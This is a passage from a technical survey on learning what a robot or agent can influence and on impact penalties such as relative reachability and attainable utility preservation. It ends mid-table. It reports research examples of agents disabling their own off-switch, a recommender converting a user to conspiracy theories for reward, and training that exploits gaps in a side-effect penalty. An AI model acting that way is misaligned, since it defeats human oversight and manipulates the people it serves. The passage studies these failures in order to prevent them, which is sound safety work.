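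The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the prediction for one action is from the average prediction over all actions. The estimate uses a network's predictions of the object's next position, with a margin of uncertainty, for 64 random actions. These predictions coincide when the arm is far away, so the measure is near zero, and they differ when the arm is close enough to hit the object.

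In a simple task where an agent has to slide an object to a goal by colliding with it, the measure detected influence with an average precision of 0.98, compared with 0.78 for a rule based on contact and 0.47 for a score based only on how unpredictable the object was. With the measure as its only reward, a simulated robot arm learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp an object, lift it and hold it in the air.

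However, the measure covers only one step ahead, so it can miss an influence completely. Suppose the robot shoves a trolley, which rolls for five seconds and knocks over a stack of boxes. At the moment of the shove, no action can move the stack within one step, so the measure for the stack is zero. It is zero again when the trolley hits the stack, because the robot is then too far away to affect either. Seitzer and colleagues leave influence between objects to future work and describe it as a prerequisite for identifying an agent's multi-step influence.

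### Following the arrows

Causal dynamics learning, the method of Wang and colleagues, does include influence between objects. It tests for an arrow from variable $i$ to variable $j$ by comparing two predictions of $j$'s next value, one that uses the whole current state $s_t$ and one that leaves out variable $i$:

$$\text{CMI}^{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t)}{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t \setminus s^i_t)}\right].$$

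If leaving out $i$ makes the prediction worse by more than a threshold, the method draws an arrow. It tests for arrows from the action in the same way. Every variable that can be reached from the action by following arrows counts as controllable, so the method works out total influence from direct links. In the trolley example, it would need to find one arrow from the action to the trolley and another from the trolley to the stack.

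Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm at a table with a movable cube, a fixed cube, a cube that moved at random, and three markers that nothing could touch. The learned graph was right about 90.2% of the 552 possible arrows. Only about 135 of those arrows are real, so a graph with no arrows at all would score about 76%. Of the arrows the method drew, 98% were real, but it found only 61% of the real ones.

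In every training run, the method still identified everything the arm could move. Many of the missing arrows came from the fixed and randomly moving cubes, which can block the arm but rarely did. Missing arrows would matter more on longer chains, because a single one can cut off everything beyond it. If the method found each arrow independently with a probability of 0.61, it would find all three arrows of a three-link chain only 23% of the time.

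Rare contacts are hard to find because the test averages over the whole log. Suppose the robot touches a box in one step out of 1,000, and leaving out the arm worsens the prediction by one nat on that step only. The average is then 0.001 nats, a tenth of the 0.01 threshold that Wang and colleagues used in one of their environments. Causal action influence avoids this problem because it gives a separate value for each situation.

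Better exploration helped only a little. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching situations that the current graph predicted badly, it found 61% of the real arrows, compared with 59% for randomly chosen skills. A curious agent found 57%. It kept moving the movable cube, which was hard to predict, instead of touching the others.

Their results on a chain of ten objects look much better, with 100% accuracy after rounding. In this simulated test, changing one object's colour changes the colours of all objects further down the chain. The whole cascade happens within a single time step, so the action changes every colour at once in the data. The method correctly learned that the action influences all of the objects. The test does not establish that the method can follow a chain of events over time, and an engineer could not use the resulting graph to work out which link to break.

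### When other agents are only background

Lamb and colleagues define the exogenous state strictly, as the aspects of the world that can never interact with the agent. In their nine-maze test, the eight randomly moving agents each stayed in their own maze, so the encoder correctly discarded them. The distractions in their robot arm experiment included people moving in the background. Discarding those people was correct only if they ignored the arm, because the arm influenced anyone who stopped to watch it.

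Another of their examples is a divided motorway, where a driver can ignore the cars on the other side of the barrier. This is usually sensible, but drivers do slow down to look at a crash across the barrier, so a car that crashes influences them.

Whether another agent is a distractor thus depends on how it would respond if the robot acted differently. Recorded videos and randomly moving agents cannot respond, so a method can safely discard them, but its success at doing so is no evidence that it would keep a person who does respond.

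Byrd and colleagues acknowledge this limit for CF-JEPA, which stores controllable and uncontrollable features separately and assumes that the uncontrollable ones never affect the controllable ones. They write that the model would need an extension to handle a person working next to the robot. Such a person can block the robot's arm, which breaks the assumption. The person can also step back when the arm swings round, so the robot influences the person too.

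The second case could easily be missed. If a person steps back half a second later, their movement carries little information about the latest motor command, so CF-JEPA's adversarial loss might not stop the encoder from storing the person as uncontrollable. Byrd and colleagues tested only sliding rectangles as distractors, so this is a prediction based on the model's design.

### Influence through another agent's decisions

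Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure influence on other agents and reward it. The reward for agent $k$ depends on how much its action $a^k$ shifts the probabilities of every other agent's action $a^j$:

$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\,\Big\|\,\sum_{\tilde{a}^k} p(a^j \mid \tilde{a}^k, s^j)\, p(\tilde{a}^k \mid s^j)\Big).$$

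The second distribution averages over the actions $\tilde{a}^k$ that agent $k$ could have taken instead. The formula resembles causal action influence, with another agent's decision in place of an object's position.

"Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning" gives agents a reward for influencing other agents' actions. In one of its games, agents collect apples and have to clean a river. An agent with this reward learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Its movement signaled an apple outside another agent's field of view, and that agent changed its plans. Nothing touched the second agent, so a detector based on contact would have missed the influence.

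The influence was also rare. In a version where agents sent each other messages, an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. A small random sample of a robot's day could therefore miss most of its influence on the people around it.

Measuring influence on people would be harder. In the basic version of their method, Jaques and colleagues read the action probabilities directly from the other agents' networks and account for those agents' internal memory, so that a shared past doesn't look like influence. Nobody can read a human worker's action probabilities or memory this way. If a bell sends both the worker and the robot to the loading bay, a model that leaves out the bell may make it look as if the worker is following the robot.

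In a later version, each agent learns to predict the others' actions from their observed behaviour. Because these predictions are less accurate for agents out of sight, Jaques and colleagues reward influence only on agents in view. An overseer who used this rule would miss a robot's influence on a worker who, out of the robot's view, takes a detour around a door it left open an hour ago. The measure also counts only the other agent's immediate response.

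High influence is not necessarily harmful. When agents could send each other messages, those most open to influence tended to earn more (the correlation was 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other). Jaques and colleagues caution that this may depend on the agents meeting repeatedly, because they would then stop listening to one that lied.

*Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) uses a different comparison, predicting how another road user would behave if the agent were not in the scene. This also captures the effect of the agent's mere presence. For example, people walk around a robot parked in a corridor, and comparing only the actions the robot could take from that spot might miss this effect.

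### Changing what people want

A person's preferences are further along the chain than their movements, and no camera records them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, treat them as part of what an AI system's actions can change. They add the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, to the transition probabilities:

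$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

In Carroll and colleagues' example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first exposure earns a reward of −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure earns +100. If doing nothing earns zero, constant exposure over $H$ steps earns $100(H - 2)$, or 800 over ten steps. A system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, as he judges it at each step, will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time have a similar objective.

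An engineer who assumes that Bob's tastes are fixed, or drift by themselves, is treating them as exogenous, meaning that the system's actions don't affect them. Training can still produce a system that exploits them, because the system only has to learn that certain actions lead to more clicks later. It can learn this without any feature that represents Bob's beliefs, so a list of its learned features could omit the influence that raises its reward. However, this argument concerns incentives in small worked examples and does not measure how much any deployed system has changed what people want.

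Judging the system by Bob's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem, because if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training starts, the best policy is to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either permits influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable behaviour. Their own proposal, which allows influence only when it is unambiguously desirable, is one of the cautious ones.

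They also point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems welcome. If the conspiracy theories are replaced with piano lessons that a child dislikes at first and later loves, the numbers need not change. An overseer could not tell which story applied even from a perfect causal graph. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable. If so, an overseer who finds that an assistant is changing its user's beliefs still has to judge whether the change is acceptable, and whether to go by the user's view of it from before or after the change.

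## Influence that the data do not show

Cameras do not record a person's preferences, and much of a warehouse is out of their view. A robot's log can also make the robot seem to influence something it cannot affect, such as the weather, and the log cannot show the effects of actions the robot never took. These problems need different remedies, and collecting more of the same data does not solve any of them.

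### A storeroom without a camera

A world is partially observable when an agent's observations don't show the world's full state. The guarantee for AC-State doesn't cover such worlds, because it assumes that each observation reveals the full state.

The corridor camera records the same image whether or not an open door has spoiled the goods in the storeroom, so an encoder trained on its images cannot learn to distinguish the two cases, whatever the training loss. If nothing in view ever depends on the goods, an engineer can treat the visible part of the warehouse as a separate world. The theorem can then hold for that smaller world, and the encoder can be complete in the theorem's sense even though it omits the robot's most costly effect.

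A single image of a rolling trolley also hides its speed, but here the earlier images contain the missing information. Wu, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Multi-Step Inverse Models for Representation Learning to Finite-Memory POMDPs*, extend multi-step inverse models to worlds like this. They assume that a short window of past observations and actions determines the current endogenous state, and that a short window of future ones does too. One encoder reads the past and another reads the future. The robot needs the second only during training, which uses recordings. The model predicts the action at time $t$ from a window that ends at $t$ and another that starts $k$ steps later. They prove that the best prediction is the same as if the model had seen the true endogenous states:

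$$P(a_t \mid \text{past}_t,\ \text{future}_{t+k}) = P(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+k}).$$

The exogenous state therefore drops out, and the argument for AC-State applies again.

A simpler design would give the network everything up to time $t+k$, but this allows shortcuts. If the history includes the actions, the network can copy the answer from its input and learn nothing about the state. If the history contains only images, the network can infer each action from the next image and store it until needed. It then has the same weaknesses as a one-step inverse model.

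Wu and colleagues tested these designs on a ball in a maze seen from above, where each command accelerated the ball. In one version, three curtains hid parts of the maze, so the ball disappeared whenever it rolled under one. The table shows the average errors when a probe estimated the ball's position and velocity from the learned features:

| What the model receives | Position | Velocity | Position, three curtains | Velocity, three curtains |
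|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single images | 2.2% | 91.5% | 13.3% | 91.9% |
| Full history, images only | 7.5% | 10.0% | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Full history with actions | 22.9% | 15.2% | 22.4% | 15.0% |
| Past and future windows with actions | 1.7% | 5.0% | 6.2% | 5.7% |

Memory recovered nearly all of the missing velocity and roughly halved the position error under the curtains. The design that could copy its answers had the largest position errors, as the theory predicts.

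The proof keeps AC-State's other assumptions, including a policy that ignores the exogenous state. Even the maze violated the assumption about future windows, because a ball that hits a wall can lose all its speed, and nothing afterwards shows how fast it was going. The method still worked, but someone investigating a robot that ran into a crate would want to know that speed, since the crate's contents can break even when the crate is undamaged.

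Memory helps with the curtains because the ball comes out again, but it doesn't help with goods that nobody ever sees. Recording more from the corridor or opening the storeroom door at random times wouldn't help either, because nobody would measure the result. A thermometer in the storeroom would solve the problem. The robot could also drive in and look, though Wu and colleagues leave it to future work to find policies that make the hidden state recoverable. Outside knowledge can partly replace a sensor. If the log shows that the door stood open for six hours, someone who knows how fast the room warms can estimate the damage.

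### A robot that seems to control the rain

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and the morning's weather lasts until evening. A robot shuts a loading door on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Over 100 days, the log would typically look like this:

| | Robot shut the door | Robot left it open |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy days | 45 | 5 |
| Dry days | 5 | 45 |

It rained on 90% of the days when the robot shut the door and on 10% of the others. A model that attributed this difference to the action would incorrectly predict that shutting the door causes rain. Another 10,000 days of data would make the two percentages more precise but would not correct the error.

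An inverse model makes a related mistake. Suppose the door is open every morning, and a dirty lens makes the later image show it in the wrong position one time in five. The table gives the lowest average loss, in bits, that an inverse model can reach for each choice of features the encoder keeps. In the last column, the robot tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to shut the door.

| The encoder keeps | Robot follows its usual rule | Robot tosses a coin |
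|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The door as it appears | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| The weather | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.72 |

Under the usual rule, an encoder with room for only one feature would keep the weather and drop the door. The coin removes this error. Because the weather doesn't affect how the coin lands, the robot shuts the door equally often on rainy and dry days, and the weather no longer helps to predict the action.

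The proofs for inverse models avoid this problem by assuming that the policy ignores the exogenous state. A robot that acts at random meets this condition. Lamb and colleagues admit that a robot that plans with a learned encoder may not, because errors in the encoder can let the background affect its choices. Lee and colleagues make the same assumption for latent action models. The assumption is strong for ordinary logs, because people and well-trained robots often respond to exogenous conditions such as the weather.

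Islam, Tomar and colleagues (2022), in *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information*, trained encoders on recordings of simulated bodies with a video playing in the background. The agent that made the recordings had also seen the video, so its actions may have depended on it, which would violate the assumption that they don't. Their multi-step inverse model still led to better policies than the methods they compared it with. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they didn't measure how much the video affected the agent's actions. The effect may have been small, since the video was irrelevant to the agent's task of running.

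Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, broke the assumption on purpose. Their simulated bodies observed lists of numbers such as joint angles, to which the researchers added a large set of distractors. A hidden random process could push the agent's actions, drive 12 of the distractors, or do both. When it did both, it was a confounder, meaning a common cause of the actions and another feature. Each method had to list the features the agent influenced. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 means no omissions and no false entries:

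| Method | No hidden influence | On actions only | On distractors only | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with actions | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Multi-step inverse model | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Test with randomised actions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

On a simulated walker, the inverse model wrongly listed an average of 8.4 of the 12 confounded distractors as controlled, while the randomised test listed 0.2. Confounding doesn't explain all of the decline in the score for mutual information, which had already dropped to 0.72 when the hidden process affected only the actions.

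For the randomised test, Liu and colleagues made 80 recordings under a baseline policy and 80 with random actions, each 200 steps long. For each feature $i$, they measured how much it changes on average over $h$ steps:

$$\Delta_i^h = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=0}^{K-1} \left| o^{(i)}_{(r+1)h} - o^{(i)}_{rh} \right|,$$

where $K$ is the number of such intervals in the recording and $h$ is 1, 5 or 10. If the two sets of recordings differ by more than chance would explain, the feature goes on the list. The test can detect weak influence. When actions accounted for only about 5% of what drove a feature, it found every such feature.

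But the test compares two policies rather than two actions, so it can miss an obvious influence. If the baseline were the robot's usual rule, the robot would shut the loading door on half of all days with or without the coin. The door would move equally often in both sets of recordings, so the test would leave it off the list. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the chosen measure is sensitive to the effect. An engineer could avoid the problem by comparing coin-toss days when the robot shut the door with coin-toss days when it left the door open.

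Random actions can do damage, and a robot that opened freezer doors at random would ruin stock. To limit the damage, the robot could follow its usual rule on nine days out of ten and toss a coin on the tenth, as long as the engineer used only the coin-toss days for the comparison.

With a sensor that records the confounder, the engineer can compare days with the same weather, but only if the robot's behavior varied on those days. If it shut the door on every rainy day, the engineer has no rainy days with the door open for comparison. Outside knowledge is the simplest remedy in the rain example, because the engineer already knows that a door can't change the weather. It is less useful for a temperature reading in an unfamiliar building.

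### A valve the robot never turned

Suppose the robot's arm could turn a valve that starts the sprinklers but never has. In the log, the sprinklers stay off whatever the robot does, as they would if the robot had no influence on them. The theorem for AC-State excludes this situation by requiring that the robot try every action in every endogenous state.

If the robot had turned the valve 300 times under the same conditions without starting the sprinklers, an engineer could be about 95% confident that a turn starts them less than 1% of the time. With no attempts, the log is compatible with any probability from zero to one.

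If the robot acts at random, it may take far too long to try the valve even once. If reaching the valve takes ten correct commands in a row, each chosen from four options, the robot succeeds about once in a million tries. Efficient exploration therefore has to be deliberate, like the stored paths of Efroni and colleagues or the planned trips through AC-State's maze.

Islam and colleagues show how well an inverse model can do when the data cover its world thoroughly. They trained an encoder on 500,000 samples from small grid worlds in which an agent pushed or pulled a block, and a probe then recovered the block's position at least 99.6% of the time. The largest grid had 64 cells, so there were at most 4,096 arrangements of agent and block, with more than 120 samples for each on average. Warehouse stock can be arranged in too many ways for any log to cover them all that thoroughly.

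They also compared recordings made by a random agent, by an agent still in training, and by an expert. The table shows the scores of policies trained on the resulting features:

| Encoder's training task | Random agent | Agent in training | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the action from the current image and one up to 15 steps later | 83 | 229 | 526 |
| Predict the action from the current image and the next one | 95 | 241 | 188 |
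| Predict the action from the current image alone | 0.5 | 229 | 497 |

With expert recordings, the current image alone worked almost as well as the current and later images together. Islam and colleagues prove that the later image adds nothing if the policy is fully predictable and ignores exogenous features. In that case, the current state already determines the action, so the encoder only has to keep what the robot uses to choose actions. The encoder can omit everything the robot changes and still score highly. Zhang and colleagues similarly advise training latent action models on data from more random policies where possible.

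In another experiment, Islam and colleagues raised the share of random actions in expert recordings from 10% to 50%. Policies got worse with every method, but less so with methods that predict actions. Poorer demonstrations would also lower the scores, so the drop doesn't show that the features became less complete.

Liu and colleagues measured completeness more directly. On the walker, their test found 97% of the features the agent influenced when the baseline policy was untrained, but only 89% when the policy had been trained for 80,000 steps. They suggest that the trained policy had settled into a narrow range of movements. They found no such difference on two other bodies. On a one-legged hopper, the test missed a quarter of the features even with an untrained policy, which they attribute to the difficulty of exploring that task.

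Even with better coverage, a model can fail to learn a feature that its training loss doesn't require. In the game with the falling fruit, Rakelly and colleagues replaced the random recordings with recordings of the best policy, and the inverse features still could not reliably represent the fruit.

### New tools and new surroundings

A list of what a robot influences depends on the robot's abilities. If the robot later receives a password for the building's control system, it can turn off the refrigeration, even though years of earlier data show no such influence. Similarly, a robot that gets better at climbing or planning can reach the valve without a hardware change.

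An old encoder may be unable to represent the new influence. The encoder that Ivashkov and colleagues trained without logged turns represented the triangle's angle poorly, so an agent that later became able to turn the triangle would have features that barely reflected the result. They did not test this, but they warn that limited data coverage restricts which plans their model can find.

Even a change in how engineers write the same commands can change a model's predictions. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) compares commands written as absolute targets with the same commands written relative to the robot's current position. On a task with a T-shaped block, the two versions produced nearly orthogonal (almost unrelated) predictions of the same future. The image encoder was frozen, so the difference arose in the forward model. A software update that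 changes the command format could therefore make a model's predictions unreliable without giving the robot any new abilities.

Changes in the surroundings also make encoders less reliable. When Islam and colleagues used recordings with unfamiliar background images, every method did worse, although their multi-step inverse model declined the least. These images changed only the scenery, whereas a new door or a new colleague would also change what the robot can influence. Good results with new scenery are no evidence that an encoder would detect that change.

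More recordings of the robot's usual behavior would not show what it could do with the valve or the password, and extra sensors would help only after the robot had used the valve or the password. Deliberate experiments would show this, but some are too damaging to run, such as testing whether the robot can start the sprinklers, which would soak the stock. An engineer could instead close the main water supply and measure whether the valve turns, or try the password on a copy of the control system. Building plans and lists of access rights can also show what a robot could affect before it has tried. The engineer would have to repeat these checks whenever the robot received a new tool, since earlier logs could not contain the tool's effects.

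## Limiting an agent's impact with learned features

An engineer can train a robot to affect less of its surroundings even without knowing everything it can affect. Suppose the warehouse robot earns a reward for every box it delivers. The reward is the same even if the robot crushes a crate on the way, so it doesn't train the robot to go around the crate. The engineer could subtract points for crushed crates, but the robot could also scrape a wall, block a fire door or leave a chilled room open, and nobody can list every such side effect in advance.

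An impact penalty is meant to discourage side effects without requiring the designer to list them. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, discuss the simplest version, penalising the distance between the current state and the initial one. They point out that an agent trained this way would resist all change, including changes that people make. They also warn that the penalty may depend heavily on how the designer represents the state. For example, the state of a spinning fan changes constantly if the features include the angle of its blades, but not if they include only whether it is on.

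Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising empowerment, the information that an agent's actions can carry about later states. But the ability to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit of empowerment, and the penalty might lead an agent to destroy a vase to remove its own option of breaking it later. The methods below instead penalise an agent for changing what it could do afterwards.

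### Measuring lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'$ is the baseline state that the penalty compares with the actual state, and $d$ measures how far apart the two are. The weight $\beta$ allows for useful changes. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty, whereas a slightly shorter path across a room would not justify breaking a vase.

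The simplest choice for $d$ is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. This reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states $s$:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

The reachability $R(x; y)$ is 1 if $x$ and $y$ are the same state, falls with the number of steps from $x$ to $y$, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. In one test, a box blocked the agent's way, and whichever way the agent pushed it, the agent ended up on the other side and could not restore the original arrangement. With the simplest penalty, the agent took the shortest path and wedged the box in a corner, while with relative reachability it pushed the box to a place where it could still be moved.

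The exact calculation covers every pair of states, which is impossible for a warehouse. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, uses a small set of $N$ auxiliary goals instead. This method, attainable utility preservation, replaces the task reward $R$ with

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s, a) = R(s, a) - \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \big|.$$

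$Q_i(s, a)$ is the reward the agent could expect for goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The action $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. Turner also divides the penalty by a scale factor, which the example below leaves out.

Suppose the warehouse robot can take a shortcut by pushing a crate into a corner, where it will be stuck permanently. Each of three auxiliary goals is worth 1 when the robot reaches it, and each step of delay reduces this value by 10%.

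| Auxiliary goal | Value if the robot waits | Value if it shoves the crate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the crate to the loading bay | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Reach the charging point | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Reach the far shelf | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.07 |

The average difference is 0.24, so with $\lambda = 1$ the shove lowers the robot's reward by 0.24 points. If the crate had stayed as easy to fetch as before, the same move would have lowered it by only 0.05.

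The robot also loses reward for getting closer to the charging point, because the formula counts gains as well as losses. Turner included gains to discourage an agent from preventing its own shutdown. An agent can't achieve any goal once someone has switched it off, so disabling the off-switch increases its ability to achieve almost all of them. In Turner's tests, a version that penalised only losses disabled the switch, while the full version with a model of the future did not.

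Turner generated the auxiliary goals at random, and in one small grid world five of them were enough to prevent the side effect. Wedging a box in a corner makes many goals harder to reach, so the auxiliary goals did not have to resemble what the designer cared about.

### Compared with which state of affairs?

The starting-state baseline compares the warehouse with how it was when the robot's shift began. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulation where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent's only task was to reach another square. Both relative reachability and attainable utility made the agent take the sushi off the belt, because eating it would remove options. A warehouse robot might likewise stop a worker from unpacking a crate.

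The inaction baseline compares the actual state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in both cases, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But this baseline can make an agent undo its work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. With several versions of the penalty, it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if it had done nothing.

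The attainable utility formula uses the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

However, the stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the robot puts a crate of glasses on a moving belt, the glasses are still intact one step later. By the time they fall, they would break even if the robot did nothing. In Turner's example, an agent has two chances to disable its off-switch. If it waits at the first chance, it can still use the second, so the two choices have almost the same value for a goal that requires staying on. With the discount factor of 0.996 from Turner's experiments, the penalty for disabling the switch at the first chance is 1, whereas it would be 250 if that choice were compared with an actual shutdown.

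One remedy is to simulate doing nothing for many further steps, once after the action and once after waiting, and compare the results. This reveals the broken glass, but Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues describe a case in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* where it is not enough. In a warehouse version of that case, the robot has to open the door of a chilled room to fetch a box. The simulation shows the room warming up, so the robot loses reward when it opens the door, whether or not it shuts the door later. Once the door is open, doing nothing means leaving it open, so the robot loses nothing more by driving away. The inaction baseline does give the robot a reason to shut the door, because it still compares the room with one whose door never opened.

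In an interview on the AXRP podcast, Krakovna said that for this reason she no longer favours the stepwise baseline. She suggested that a better task reward, such as one given for every moment the vase is intact, could stop an agent from undoing its own work. She also said that "doing nothing" is hard to define outside toy worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving agent that might conclude that the least disruptive choice is to let go of the wheel.

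### Keeping later tasks possible

The future-tasks method starts from a reason why side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. At the end of its current task, the agent earns an extra reward for the later tasks it could still complete. In a world without chance events, this reward is

$$\beta \sum_i F(i)\, \gamma^{\max(n_i,\, n'_i)},$$

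where $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1, and $n_i$ is the number of steps the task would take from the current state. The number $n'_i$ is how many steps it would take if the agent had done nothing so far.

If the robot could now deliver a crate in three steps, but would have needed five had it done nothing, it earns only $\gamma^5$, so it gains nothing by making later tasks easier than they would have been. If a worker was going to remove the crate anyway, $n'_i$ is infinite and the term is zero, so the robot has no reason to stop the worker. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in such a world, an agent with no task reward can do no better than follow the baseline.

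They have no satisfactory version for worlds with chance events. Suppose a worker comes for the crate on one day in ten. The robot should let the worker take the crate on that day and leave it intact on the other nine, but an average over all ten days does not distinguish the two cases.

The experiments also compared exact values in the formula with learned ones. In four small grid worlds, an agent without the extra reward caused one, one, two and three side effects per episode. Calculating the values exactly reduced this to zero in three of the worlds but ran out of memory in the fourth. When a neural network estimated the values, between 12% and 35% of the side effects remained.

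### SafeLife, and a penalty built on one learned number

The closest test of a penalty built on a learned encoder was run in SafeLife, an environment that Wainwright and Eckersley based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their eight neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells, but nothing for sparing the fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with how they would have developed without the agent.

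In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) let an agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder to reduce each image the agent saw to a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how its actions affected the total auxiliary reward it could collect, and then trained on its task with the attainable utility penalty. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

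| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% of the unpenalised agent's | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

This encoder learned to reconstruct images without using the agent's actions, and nothing in its training favoured features the agent could influence over those that changed by themselves. The results therefore show that a penalty on a learned feature can work in a fairly complex world, but they don't show whether controllable features would work better or worse. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on the same levels used for training.

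When Turner and colleagues replaced the encoder with a random weighted sum of the pixels, the penalty left more side effects on all four tasks, but it still removed 48% of them on the task with random new cells. The encoder's learned features therefore helped somewhat, but a penalty based on a nearly arbitrary number can also discourage damage. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns lowers the value an agent can attain for many different goals, so a drop in any one of these values is some sign of damage.

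On the first task, they also tried encoders that output 4, 16 or 64 numbers. The agent usually caused more side effects with these than with the one-number encoder, although 16 numbers worked well when every episode took place on a new level. Goals built from larger encodings were harder to learn, so the agent probably estimated the penalty badly. Even a complete list of controllable features could lead to the same problem, because the agent would still have to learn how each action affects its ability to achieve every goal built from the list.

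A cruder penalty counted every cell that differed from its state at the start of the episode. On the tasks of removing red cells and building among more green cells, the agent with this penalty caused fewer side effects than the agent with the learned penalty, but earned less reward. On the task with random new cells, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

### The case for controllable features

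New cells kept appearing whatever the agent did, and the crude measure penalized the agent for them. A warehouse robot would have the same problem if its penalty compared each camera image with the first one of the day. The robot would lose reward as clouds crossed the skylights. It could not stop the clouds, but it could turn its camera to a blank wall or end its shift early. If an encoder kept only what the robot influences, the clouds would not affect the penalty and the robot would not have this reason to look away. The penalty would also vary less at random, so the robot could learn more quickly which of its actions incur a penalty.

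Controllable features would therefore give the robot less reason to interfere with changes it did not cause, but some reason would remain. The crate that a worker unpacks is still a controllable feature, since the robot could have moved it, so with the starting-state baseline the robot would still have a reason to guard it. To avoid this, the penalty has to depend on whether the robot caused this particular change. With the one-step measure by Seitzer and colleagues, a robot at the other end of the aisle could avoid the penalty, but so would one whose trolley rolls away and knocks over a stack of boxes.

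If the robot can accurately compare acting with doing nothing, it doesn't need special features to ignore the clouds. They drift the same way whether the robot acts or waits, so they add nothing to the difference between $Q_i(s, a)$ and $Q_i(s, \varnothing)$. Controllable features would help mainly when the robot's estimates of these values are poor, or when nobody can simulate the outcome of doing nothing.

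No published experiment appears to have tested an impact penalty computed from features that an encoder learned for controllability. *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (Ni, Ehsani and colleagues, 2021) comes closest. Its simulated robot carried an object through a home and lost reward for displacing anything else. The robot succeeded without disturbing other objects in 46.5% of episodes, and in 46.9%, practically the same, when the researchers also trained its encoder with an inverse model. But the penalty used the simulator's exact record of every object's position, so this result is only weak evidence about a penalty computed from the encoder's output.

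Recent work on language-model agents does not fill the gap. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects in evaluations rather than in training. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the attainable utility penalty to such agents, but calculate it from several overseers' scores for each proposed action.

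### Training towards the gaps

A penalty misses any effect that its features leave out. This can happen because no camera shows the effect, because its trace has faded, or because the encoder stored it in the part of the representation labelled uncontrollable.

Training makes such omissions worse because it selects for behaviour that earns the most reward after the penalty. Suppose the robot can deliver a box by three routes, and the encoder represents the boxes in the aisle but not the temperature of the chilled room. The table gives the task reward and damage for each route in the same units.

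| Route | Task reward | Damage to boxes | Damage from warming | Reward with the encoder's penalty | Reward with a complete penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the aisle, knocking boxes over | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Through the chilled room, leaving the door open | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Round by the yard | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

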